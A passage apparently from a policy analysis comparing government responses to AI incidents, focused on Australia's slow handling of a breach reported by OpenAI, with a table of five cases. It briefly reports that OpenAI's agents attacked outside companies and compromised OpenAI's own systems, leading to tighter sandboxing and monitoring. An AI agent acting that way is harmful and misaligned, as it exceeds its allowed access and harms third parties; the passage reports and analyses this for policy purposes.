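The government also lost time. OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. It took nine days to reach the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. A lead authority would give developers one obvious place to report, but Australia could also fix this without a new law by telling developers which existing agency to call and telling that agency whom to inform.

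The breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. By 25 September, Australia was planning AI laws from 2027 that might require companies to report security breaches by their products, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). Information Age says the breach gave the government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation, so it may have strengthened a change already under way. The breach is still the most direct evidence of a government losing confidence in coordination. But the failure was narrow, and Australia learned that it needed a reporting duty, a much smaller addition to existing law than a full regime for frontier AI.

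### Public pressure and the speed of the response

Enforcement is usually slower than these cases suggest. The ChatGPT leak, the Grok images and the Hugging Face breach were all in the news before authorities took their main steps, and officials had strong political reasons to be seen acting. The DMA and competition cases involved less of this pressure and took years. An authority that can act in ten days during a widely reported scandal may leave a less visible danger unaddressed for months.

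Companies also changed their conduct under pressure, without being ordered to. By 26 August, OpenAI was adding more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It had its own reasons, since agents that attack outside companies are bad for business and part of the attack had compromised OpenAI's own systems. The improvement is therefore hard to credit to either old or new law.

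Five incidents are too few to compare success rates, and three of them involve OpenAI. That may reflect how much the company disclosed as well as how its agents behaved. The comparison can't include incidents that nobody noticed or that a developer kept to itself, which are the ones a reporting duty is meant to uncover. The most recent cases are only months old, so the speeds in the table are mostly times to a first step.

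| Incident | Gap | Conflict | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None for personal data | None between authorities, but the task force left the main legal question open | Order in 10 days; service restored in 39 days; fine after 19 months, annulled after 3 years |
| Grok images, from December 2025 | Britain's online safety law did not cover the separate app | None apparent; several inquiries overlap | First changes in about 2 weeks; Dutch court order in 3 months |
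| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Export law worked in practice, on an uncertain legal basis | None apparent | Restriction imposed and lifted within weeks |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not reportable in California; no clear duty to take precautions in testing | None between authorities; lawsuits may discourage reporting | Victim announced it within a week; California sued after 4 months |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | No clear duty on OpenAI to notify Australia | None apparent | Agency told after 83 days; new law planned for 2027 |
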